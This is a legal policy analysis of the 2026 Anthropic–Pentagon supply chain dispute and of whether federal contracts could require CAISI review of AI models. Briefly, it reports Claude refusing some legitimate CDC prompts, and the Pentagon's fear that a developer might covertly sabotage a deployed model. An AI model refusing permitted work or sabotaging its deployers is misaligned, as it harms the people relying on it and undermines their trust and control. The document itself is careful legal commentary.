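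Something close to this happened in 2026, although CAISI was not involved. The Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its models. When the company refused, the administration tried to shut it out of all federal business. Civil liberties groups backed Anthropic in court, with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute joining the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). In a second case, the American Civil Liberties Union and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, supported the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

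### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputed. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see what the military asked the model to do. Those limits were in place when the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

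In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

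Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

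On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation soon afterwards and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that made tires for army trucks from using Claude to run its payroll. Agencies began removing Claude the same day, and Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3.

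Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the Pentagon's risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the orders. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the disputed agreement. Most of the pressure therefore came from the threat to Anthropic's other business.

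### How the courts ruled

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one for each law. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the measures on March 26, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation," according to AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to pause the designation under the other law. Its judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. They decided only who would bear the risk while the case continued, and they agreed to hear the case quickly.

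The final rulings, on August 27 and September 25, also went in opposite directions.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| **Who can pose a supply chain risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Why the Pentagon acted** | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
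| **Skipped procedures** | Unlawful | Harmless error |
| **Result** | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation upheld |

Lin found the motive for retaliation in the officials' own words. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company." Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance." Michael had written in a four-page risk assessment that the danger grew as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government then had to prove it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private, and Lin held that it had not proved this. The Pentagon had worked under the same two limits for about two years without calling them a security risk.

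The government's security case also narrowed during the lawsuit. Michael had warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access a model once the military had deployed it. Instead, it cited the possibility that Anthropic would secretly sabotage a future version, and a loss of "trust." Lin replied that the military tests each new version before using it and decides when to deploy it.

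She also ruled that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first telling it why or letting it respond. She found that Congress had written section 3252 to deal with covert sabotage, not an open argument about contract terms. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

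The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier, so it did not have to buy Claude. Judge Lin also rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers simply by telling agencies to stop using its products.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one. The law it applied covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control," so Anthropic's motives did not matter, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges pointed to two incidents. In one, Claude would not answer questions from an agency's researchers.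 In the other, Anthropic claimed that an operation the military might carry out would violate the company's terms of use. The Pentagon feared that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that fear reasonable. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

Lin gives a much milder account of what appear to be the same two incidents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

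The majority also held that the designation had nothing to do with Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A respectable legal argument supports this holding. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) accepts that Anthropic took a principled stand and explained it publicly, but argues that refusing a contract term is not itself speech. On that view, the Pentagon may drop a supplier for refusing a term but not for publicly explaining the refusal. But Michael's assessment included complaints about both, and it is hard to see why Anthropic's remarks to the press would make its software more dangerous.

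The Pentagon did have a legitimate interest. According to Michael, Anthropic had suggested that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits, which no commander would want to do during an operation. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump research group, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but should not reserve control over lawful military uses of a tool the mission depends on. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but it does not explain why the Department of Veterans Affairs had to stop using Claude, or why a tire maker should.

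Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026) predicted that day that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

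Both final rulings still stood going into December. Lin's injunction stops civilian agencies from carrying out Trump's order, so they can buy Claude. The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts. Its contractors must remove Claude from that work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the same law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do.

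### Refusals, lawful use and viewpoint in GSA's clause

GSA's March draft, released a week after Trump's order, included two terms that would have put much the same demand into civilian contracts. Under one, an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The other was the license for any lawful government purpose.

An agency can have good reasons to want such terms. The CDC studies dangerous diseases, so it has little use for a model that refuses to discuss them. But a ban on refusals can conflict with model review. When CAISI tests a model's safeguards, it wants the model to refuse a request for help with a pathogen. If GSA counted the developer's rule against such help as a discretionary policy, the developer would have to keep the refusal to satisfy CAISI and remove it to satisfy GSA. The clause would need an exception for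 safeguards that CAISI had tested.

The draft also included the "Unbiased AI Principles" from Trump's executive order of July 2025. The first principle is that a language model should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is that it should be politically neutral and avoid ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity programs as its example of such dogmas. A neutrality rule that names only one side's ideas gives officials an obvious way to penalize models for expressing that side's views.

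The September clause kept the neutrality duty only in its weaker "reasonable efforts" form. But an official who disliked a model's refusals could still use GSA's right to suspend a model at any time, even if the contract did not mention refusals. Hegseth's January memorandum requires the lawful-use term in military contracts regardless of GSA's clause.

### What the Constitution allows

A developer has no right to a federal contract, but under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not withhold a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if it could withhold it for many other reasons. For AI developers, that right is mainly freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has set most of the relevant limits in four cases.

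In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools challenged a statute that took federal money from universities unless they gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court upheld the statute unanimously because it regulated what the schools did and left them free to criticize the military. The Court added that Congress could have directly ordered the schools to admit recruiters, so it could also make their funding depend on it.

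The Court drew the opposite conclusion in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded groups that fought HIV and AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what a group says outside the funded program. The requirement was unconstitutional because a group that professes a belief as a condition of funding cannot then disown it in its other work.

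*Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) concerned a trash hauler in Kansas who criticized the county commissioners and then lost his contract. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation, although judges must weigh the government's interests as a customer. It left open whether the same protection applies to a company bidding for its first contract.

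In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because it supported gun rights. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies to punish someone else's views, and it let the lawsuit proceed. Hegseth's order that contractors cut ties with Anthropic looks very similar. Lin cited the case when she rejected the government's claim that contract negotiations could not involve protected speech.

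An access condition would probably survive a challenge under these cases. CAISI's testers would be much like the recruiters in *FAIR*, since the developer would have to let them in but would not have to agree with them. Even a condition that covered the whole company might be acceptable, because a whole university could lose funding when one of its schools barred recruiters. A developer could reply that the Court relied partly on Congress's special powers over the military. That reply would be stronger if the president imposed the condition alone than if Congress put it in a defense bill.

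**A pass condition on dangerous capabilities** is harder to defend when it covers models that the government does not buy. Suppose the standard bars all of the developer's models from giving working instructions for attacking a hospital network. The developer would have to change its models' answers to private customers, and it could argue that the government was controlling speech outside the contract, as in the HIV case. Courts have not settled how far a model's answers count as its developer's speech. In a related setting, Dorf on Law raises the possibility that they do, because language models are "in a sense built out of expression."

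The government would answer that it was regulating a dangerous product. This is convincing for a model that can carry out an attack itself, because breaking into a network doesn't express an opinion. It is less convincing for a standard on large-scale manipulation, which Americans for Responsible Innovation included in its August blueprint, because testing for manipulative political messages comes close to judging the messages themselves. A pass condition is therefore legally safest when it applies only to the product being sold, or when its standard covers only narrow technical dangers such as cyberattacks.

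Whether **a condition on a model's viewpoints** is constitutional depends even more on which models it covers. Veterans Affairs can reasonably insist that its own letter summarizer avoid political commentary, because the agency decides what its letters say. But if a developer could sell to the government only by making its public chatbot give the administration's preferred answers on immigration, the condition would almost certainly be unconstitutional. Trump's order is legally safer because it applies to models that agencies buy. Developers could still face pressure to change the public version, because maintaining two versions is expensive.

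These cases protect speech but give no special protection to decisions made for safety. If the D.C. Circuit's majority is right that a developer can lose business for refusing a contract term, then it can lose business for refusing to let CAISI test a model and also for refusing to allow autonomous weapons. Supporters of review would welcome the first result, but they could not easily keep it while rejecting the second. Any legal distinction between a safety term and a military demand has to come from the contract or from a statute.

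### Trade secrets handed over in review

Developers also risk losing control of what they hand over. An unreleased model can reveal a company's plans, and a tester who has the weights could copy the whole product.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data so that it could sell its pesticides. The agency could use that data to assess competitors' products and could make some of it public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government has to pay if it takes them. Whether the agency had taken anything depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

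- Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or disclosing them against that guarantee could be a taking.
- After 1978, the statute told companies in advance how the agency would use their data. A company that submitted it anyway had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell.

A review clause could follow the later version by giving notice that CAISI might share its findings with the NSA. A developer that signed would then have little basis for claiming compensation if CAISI did so. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend the reasoning in *Monsanto* to raisin growers, because selling ordinary produce is not a special benefit from the government. A federal contract is such a benefit, so that reasoning should apply fairly well.

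The developer would have a much better claim if the clause promised secrecy and an official broke the promise. But under *Monsanto* the usual remedy is compensation afterward, which would do little for a company whose weights had reached a rival. The clause should therefore reduce what can leak. CAISI could run its tests on the developer's own computers where possible, so that the weights never leave, and the contract could limit how long officials keep any copy.

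A review clause should also say that the government may use the versions without safeguards that developers lend CAISI only for testing, and that CAISI may not pass them to anyone for another purpose. The Pentagon wanted a model with fewer limits for its own operations. If CAISI held an unrestricted copy, another agency might ask to use it, and the developer would have helped to defeat its own policy.

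### Keeping review separate from pressure

Supporters of contract conditions can reply that the government coerced Anthropic without any system of model review. Officials used social media posts, a four-page memorandum and laws written for other purposes. A review with published rules might leave them less room to improvise.

Published criteria would exclude irrelevant reasons for failing a model. If a clause said that CAISI tests only whether a model helps with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, an official could not fail a model because its developer gave a hostile interview. A narrow scope would also keep reviewers from judging the developer's policies on surveillance and weapons, which are matters for the agency that wants to use the model. The agency could still reject those policies and buy elsewhere, but it could not present its decision as a safety finding.

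Anthropic would have benefited from a right to respond before a decision takes effect. Michael's assessment relied on the belief that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. Lin concluded that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" this misunderstanding if the Pentagon had shown the company the assessment first. A developer should get CAISI's findings in writing, have time to correct mistakes, and be able to appeal to someone who did not conduct the tests. An appeal matters less under an access condition, but the developer would still need one if officials claimed it had withheld access.

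The tester should also have no stake in the contract. The Pentagon's rules assign supply chain risk assessments to its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating with the company he was assessing. Carson's proposal that reviewers step aside when their agency has a dispute with the developer would deal with that conflict. Giving the work to CAISI would also help, if the White House let it work independently.

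Independent tests can protect a developer as well. The military's own testing of Claude was part of the evidence against the claim that Anthropic could hide sabotage in it. But the D.C. Circuit relied on refusals that Anthropic had already helped to fix, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) makes the same point. CAISI findings would give officials much more material of this sort. The clause should require CAISI to record when a developer has fixed a problem and bar agencies from using a finding to punish the developer under another law.

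A contract clause cannot do all of this by itself. In most cases, the law that the D.C. Circuit applied already requires notice to the company before a designation. The Pentagon gave none, and the majority called this harmless because notice would not have changed Hegseth's mind. A president who wanted to punish a developer could similarly ignore the review clause and use the designation power. Only Congress can prevent that, for example by stating that a supplier's openly declared limits on use do not make it a supply chain risk. The full D.C. Circuit could also narrow the power if it rehears the case and adopts Henderson's reading of the law.

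## Whether the president can impose the condition without Congress

A president can probably order agencies to buy only AI models that CAISI has tested. He would have a much weaker legal basis for ordering them to reject a company because one of its other models had failed a test. The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government may choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it buys. But that power belongs first to Congress, and the president has only what Congress has delegated to him, mostly through the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, or Procurement Act.

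### What the Procurement Act gives the president

Congress passed the Act after a commission under former president Herbert Hoover found widespread waste in federal buying. The Act created GSA and put the president in charge of purchasing policy. Its purpose, under section 101 of Title 40 of the U.S. Code, is to give the government "an economical and efficient system" for buying property and services. Section 121(a) lets the president set policies that he "considers necessary to carry out this subtitle," if they are consistent with it.

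Judges disagree about which parts of the procurement statute the president may carry out. Some include the statement of purpose in section 101, so they ask only whether a condition has a close enough link, or nexus, to economy and efficiency in purchasing. Others include only the operative provisions, which tell agencies how to buy. On that view, the president can direct agencies to use powers Congress gave them but cannot give them new ones.

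Suppose the president tells Veterans Affairs to buy software that summarizes letters only if CAISI has reviewed the model. Under the nexus test, government lawyers would have to explain how the review saves money or gets the agency better software. The stricter test would require them to find a statutory provision that lets Veterans Affairs put such a requirement in a solicitation.

### The D.C. Circuit's nexus test

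The nexus test comes from the D.C. Circuit's 1979 decision in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*. President Carter had set voluntary limits on wage and price increases across the economy to slow inflation. Companies seeking federal contracts worth more than $5 million had to certify that they were following the limits. Labor unions sued, and the court upheld the program 6–3. It found a "sufficiently close nexus" because contractors that held down their prices would charge the government less, and lower inflation would reduce the government's costs later.

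*Kahn* helps supporters of model review. The judges read economy and efficiency to include quality and suitability, so a president need not show that every test saves money. Carter's limits also applied to a contractor's business in general, including its prices for private customers, much as a company-level condition would. But the court warned that it was not writing the president "a blank check," and stressed the likely savings.

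In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down an order by President Clinton that barred agencies from contracting with employers that hired permanent replacements for workers on a lawful strike. The court held that the order conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, which leaves employers free to hire such replacements. According to a later opinion in the case on FindLaw, the government had conceded that a president could not create a conflict with a prohibition in another statute. A law journal article, *AFL-CIO v. Allbaugh*, suggests that the court read the labor law too broadly.

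No federal statute protects a developer's freedom to refuse model review, so *Reich* would not block a review condition today. But in June 1995 the same court had allowed business groups to sue before the government punished anyone, according to FindLaw's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Reich*. The court found enough hardship in employers already having to choose between giving up replacement workers and risking their contracts. A developer could similarly challenge a review order before losing a sale.

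In *UAW-Labor Employment and Training Corp. v. Chao*, the D.C. Circuit (2003) explained that, at least in labor law, the limits from its *Reich* decision apply when the government uses contracts to regulate, but not when it acts as an ordinary buyer. President George W. Bush had required contractors to post notices telling employees that they did not have to join a union. The court accepted his explanation that better-informed workers are more productive, even though the order might have raised the government's costs.

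Government lawyers have read these cases as giving the president wide latitude. In an opinion written before 2002, the Justice Department said that every court to consider the question had found the president's authority to be broad. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* says that even an "attenuated link" to economy and efficiency might be enough.

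### The vaccine and minimum wage cases

Courts deferred less to presidents after September 2021, when President Biden ordered contractors to have their employees vaccinated against Covid-19. He argued that fewer sick days would make contract work more efficient. It looks like a stronger argument than the one about union notices, but most appeals courts that considered the argument rejected it.

In *Kentucky v. Biden* (2022), the Sixth Circuit refused to let the mandate take effect while the case continued. It reasoned that a statement of purpose helps judges interpret a statute's other provisions but gives the president no power of its own. The Ninth Circuit adopted the same reasoning in *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024). The Fifth Circuit ruled against the mandate in *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022), worrying that Biden's argument would also let a president make contractors certify that their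 employees took daily vitamins or lived in smoke-free homes. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Fifth Circuit relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize any executive power of vast economic and political significance.

The Eleventh Circuit's *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022) has the fullest discussion of purchasing law. Judge Grant wrote that Congress had let agencies set "specific, output-related standards" for what they buy, but not general health rules for the people who make it. She also applied the major questions doctrine. But the reasoning was hers alone, because Judge Edmondson agreed only with the result and Judge Anderson thought the vaccine mandate lawful. The court limited the relief to the states and companies that had sued, so a developer that won a similar case would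 not automatically free its competitors from the condition.

The mandate won only once on appeal, in the Ninth Circuit's *Mayes v. Biden* (2023). The judges applied the nexus test and held that the major questions doctrine does not limit the president. ABA Journal's *Creating circuit split, 9th Circuit rules Biden had power to require vaccines* reported that a Trump appointee wrote the opinion. Biden withdrew the mandate on May 9, 2023, before the ruling became final, according to a later order in *Mayes*. The court then vacated its opinion because the case was moot, meaning there was no longer a dispute to decide, so the opinion is no longer precedent.

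Biden had also raised the minimum wage for contractors' employees to $15 an hour. In *Bradford v. Department of Labor* (2024), the Tenth Circuit upheld the rule as applied to companies that run recreation services on federal land under permits. It held that the president may set policies he considers necessary for economical and efficient purchasing, and that the wage rule advanced those aims.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed six months later in *Nebraska v. Su*. It held that the president can carry out only the Act's operative provisions and that none of them supported a national minimum wage. It added that the rule would have failed the nexus test anyway. The Labor Department expected the rule to cost contractors $1.7 billion a year, acknowledged that federal spending would probably rise, and claimed only that higher productivity would offset part of the cost. Judge Gabriel Sanchez dissented,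 writing that judges are "ill-equipped" to second-guess such purchasing decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s $15 Federal Contractor Wage Rule Nixed by Ninth Cir*.

In February 2025 the Fifth Circuit upheld the same wage rule (Bloomberg Law, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Biden $15 Contractor Wage Case as Moot*, 2025). Trump then revoked Biden's order, and the court withdrew its opinion after both sides agreed that it should (*Texas v. Biden*, 5th Cir. 2025).

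The answer therefore depends partly on where a developer sues, because an appeals court's rulings bind only the lower courts in its region. The D.C., Fourth and Tenth Circuits have used some form of the nexus test, while the Sixth Circuit and the Ninth Circuit panel in *Su* rejected it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. The Supreme Court came closest to the question in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). It noted that the Act does not specifically mention employment discrimination, but did not decide whether a president could still use it to ban discrimination by contractors.

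The recent litigation over diversity programs leaves the question open too. In Executive Order 14173, signed in January 2025, Trump told agencies to make contractors certify that they run no diversity programs that violate antidiscrimination law. A federal judge in Maryland blocked the requirement, but the Fourth Circuit let it take effect in March 2025 and vacated the judge's injunction in February 2026. That dispute mainly concerned free speech and vagueness, not the Procurement Act. The certification was also easier to defend than a review condition would be, because contractors only had to promise to obey existing law, and no existing law requires review.

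### Three versions of the clause

| What the clause requires | Nexus test | Operative provisions test | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI may test the model the agency is buying | Probably passes | Passes if the test fits the agency's needs | Probably does not apply |
| CAISI may test all of the seller's frontier models | Could pass, with a good explanation | Probably fails | Might apply |
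| The agency rejects any seller whose unreleased models fail | Doubtful | Almost certainly fails | Probably applies |

**Testing the model being bought.** Under the nexus test, a president could defend this clause by arguing that testing shows whether a product is suitable. Under the stricter test, he could rely on 41 U.S.C. 3306, which lets an agency "specify its needs" and set minimum standards of performance. The same section allows restrictive conditions only to the extent that the agency needs them or another law authorizes them. Testing whether a model leaks medical records would be easier to justify under that limit than testing whether it gives help with pathogens.

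Covering every purchase would also be risky. Judge Grant objected to the vaccine mandate partly because it applied regardless of what a given project required. Carter's program allowed waivers for essential products with no other feasible supplier, and for companies that might not survive losing a contract. A review order would be easier to defend if agencies could waive it, for example when a tool handles no sensitive data.

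**Testing all of the seller's frontier models** needs a longer explanation. The best one is probably that agencies keep upgrading, so the model a developer is training today may be running the letter summarizer next year, and an early test could prevent an expensive replacement. The government could also borrow the inflation argument from *Kahn* and say that safer models would mean fewer attacks on federal networks. But testing would reduce attacks only if CAISI found a weakness, the developer fixed it, and attackers lacked another model that worked as well. Carter's price limits affected federal costs much more directly.

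A judge who required an operative provision would probably reject the clause, because an agency buying a letter summarizer has no obvious need to examine a model it will never use. The clause is even harder to defend when the contractor resells another company's model. In *Liberty Mutual Insurance Co. v. Friedman* (1981), the Fourth Circuit held that the president's antidiscrimination rules could not reach an insurer whose only connection to federal work was that it insured contractors, because the link to federal costs was too weak. A developer that only licenses its model to a reseller could make a similar argument, although its connection to the product is closer than the insurer's was.

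**Barring a seller over an unreleased model** has the weakest link to economical purchasing. Suppose Veterans Affairs tests a letter summarizer and finds that it works well and keeps records safe, but the seller's next model fails CAISI's cyberattack test. If the condition forces the agency to buy a worse or more expensive summarizer, it makes the purchase less economical. The D.C. Circuit tolerated some extra cost in *Chao*, but the *Su* panel counted it against the government.

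The president could reply that a developer of dangerous models is an unreliable supplier. That could justify a closer look at the company, but it does not show that the summarizer is unsafe. If the clause is really meant to stop the developer from releasing the other model, a judge could easily conclude that the president is regulating the industry rather than buying software.

### When the major questions doctrine applies

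The Ninth Circuit panel in *Su* described the doctrine as two questions. Judges first ask whether the government has found a novel and transformative power in an old statute, and then whether its action has vast economic and political significance. If both answers are yes, the government must point to clear authorization from Congress. The panel answered no to the first question and stopped there, because President Obama had already used the Act to set a minimum wage for contractors and President Trump had mostly kept it.

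Agencies have long tested what they buy, and GSA already reserves the right to test language models, so the first version of the clause would not be a major change. The third version would use a 1949 purchasing law to influence which AI models companies release to the public. Carter's price limits are the closest precedent for such a broad condition, but he did not use them to decide whether a private product was safe enough to sell.

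A condition strong enough to change what developers release is also more likely to need clear authorization from Congress. If a developer gets 2% of its revenue from federal agencies, the government can say that the developer is free to decline and would lose little, but the condition looks more like a command to the industry if refusing would mean losing much of the developer's business.

Judges disagree about whether the doctrine limits presidents. The *Mayes* panel held that it does not. The *Su* panel left the question open, although Judge Ryan Nelson wrote separately that it does. *A Missed Opportunity*, a note in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that the courts were right to block the vaccine mandate but wrong to use this doctrine against a power that Congress gave the president himself.

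The Supreme Court has since helped developers somewhat. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that an emergency powers law did not let Trump impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, so they evidently think the doctrine can limit a president. The other three reached the same result by interpreting the statute in the ordinary way.

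Unsuccessful bills can also raise doubts about a president's power. The Congressional Research Service noted that a 2011 draft executive order requiring contractors to disclose political spending raised additional questions because it resembled a bill Congress had considered but not enacted. Congress is now debating whether to make model review compulsory. If a president added nearly the same requirement to contracts, developers could argue that he was making a decision that Congress had not yet made.

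### Limits in purchasing law

Even a president with enough authority under the Procurement Act must follow other federal procurement rules. Agencies must generally seek full and open competition, and a company can file a protest before a contract is awarded, arguing that a requirement restricts competition too much. Suppose a small company offers Veterans Affairs a good letter summarizer, but CAISI has no time to test its model. The company would lose the sale because of the government's backlog and would have strong grounds for a protest. An access condition is legally safer if CAISI will review any serious bidder's model by a fixed deadline, or if the agency waives the condition when CAISI cannot.

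Most AI products that agencies buy are commercial, meaning that the seller also offers them to the public. For these products, the purchasing rules have long limited agencies, as far as practicable, to clauses that a law or executive order requires or that match customary commercial practice. Private companies do not customarily ask for a CAISI review before they buy a chatbot, so GSA would have trouble adding a review clause on its own. An executive order requiring the clause would solve that problem, but only if the president had the authority to issue it.

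Under 41 U.S.C. 1707, an agency must publish a purchasing policy for public comment if the policy would have a significant cost or administrative impact on contractors. The agency must generally wait 60 days before the policy takes effect. Officials can skip this step in urgent and compelling circumstances, but the policy is then temporary while they collect comments. A newly discovered danger in a model already on sale might qualify as urgent and compelling, though a general wish to move quickly probably would not.

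How these rules apply to a class deviation, the quick route that GSA took with its language model clause, is less clear. Will describes that deviation as policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking. But whether section 1707 applies depends on a policy's effect on contractors, not its name. A deviation that made every AI seller obtain a CAISI review would surely have a significant effect, so a court might block it if the agency had not asked for comments. GSA is better protected because it took comments on its June draft. An administration that put a review clause into contracts within weeks would not have that defense.

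The agency must respond sensibly to the comments it collects. In *Su* the government argued that judges could not review the Labor Department's reasoning, since the president had ordered the result. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument and faulted the department for considering no alternative to the $15 wage. An agency writing a review clause should therefore explain why it rejected milder options, such as accepting the developer's own test results or a private auditor's report.

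**The ban on debarment without process** is mainly a problem for the third version. An agency does not debar a developer by rejecting a model that fails to meet the terms of one solicitation. But if a failed test excluded the developer from all federal work, that would be debarment in practice, and the government would have to follow the debarment procedure. Google, for example, sells agencies email and cloud storage as well as AI. A clause that ended those sales because of an unreleased model would be hard to describe as anything but a ban on the company. Limiting the consequences to AI purchases would reduce the risk, but a developer that sells only AI would still be excluded from all federal sales.

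The president may have less authority to impose the condition on military contracts. The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022) notes that the statute behind much of the Pentagon's purchasing lacks the language about an economical and efficient system. Yet presidents have cited only the Procurement Act for orders that cover both civilian and military contracts. A judge who insisted on an operative provision might find that the Act has none for the Pentagon. The Pentagon could still write a review clause under its own contracting powers, and that would be safer than relying on the president's.

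### Whether section 3(c) stands in the way

Trump complicated the question in section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 by disclaiming any mandatory preclearance requirement for releasing or distributing AI models. Lawyers can read the disclaimer in two ways.

On the narrow reading, section 3(c) does not affect contracts. A developer that refuses review can still release its model to everyone except the federal government, so the condition is neither mandatory nor a preclearance requirement for release. The words "nothing in this section" also limit only what section 3 authorizes, and a president who relied on the Procurement Act would be using a different power. Section 5(a) of the order, in the Federal Register, supports this reading because it preserves the authority agencies already have by law.

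*Kahn* supports it too, because the case involved a very similar sentence. When Congress created the council that monitored Carter's wage and price limits, it provided that nothing in "this Act" authorized mandatory economic controls. A trial judge thought this made the contract condition illegal. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, partly because no one has a right to a federal contract and the program carried no civil or criminal penalties. It also held that the sentence was irrelevant because Carter had based the condition on the Procurement Act, not the law that created the council.

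Under the broad reading, the condition is judged by its effect. Delivering a model to an agency is a form of distribution, and under this clause the developer could not deliver it until the government had reviewed it. The argument is much stronger for a company-level pass condition, under which a developer that wants to keep its federal business needs the government's approval before releasing any frontier model. Most people would call that preclearance, even if the penalty is a lost contract rather than a fine.

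The choice of reviewer could also matter. If agencies bought only from developers that had gone through the order's voluntary framework, the government would be using section 3 to require something the section makes optional. A condition based on CAISI's own agreements would avoid this problem because those agreements do not depend on the order.

The narrow reading is better for an access condition that CAISI administers, because it fits the words of the order and *Kahn* is a close precedent. It is less convincing for a condition that gives officials a say over every release. The *Kahn* judges also had another reason for their view. Congress had just renewed the council's statute while knowing about the contract program, and it has done nothing comparable for model review.

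Section 3(c) is a weak barrier because Trump or a later president could change it by signing another order. Companies also can't enforce it against the government in court, since the order creates no such rights under section 5(c). Section 3(c) mostly restrains officials who might add a review condition without asking the White House. The law firm Taft told clients in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the order's classified benchmarks might still inform future purchasing standards.

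### What Congress would need to enact

Congress might be able to authorize the first version of the clause with one sentence letting agencies require that CAISI has had access to a model before they buy it. Section 3306 already permits restrictive conditions "as authorized by law," so with that sentence in place, a judge would no longer have to ask whether Veterans Affairs itself needs a test for pathogens. The sentence should also cover military purchases and commercial products.

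A company-level access condition would need more detail. Congress would have to define which developers and models it covers, and state that agencies may refuse to buy from a developer that withholds a covered model, even if another company holds the contract. Congress has made similar rules before. Judge Grant pointed out that the Clean Air Act bars the government from contracting with companies that have criminally violated air pollution standards. She also cited the 2018 supply chain law that the Pentagon later used against Anthropic.

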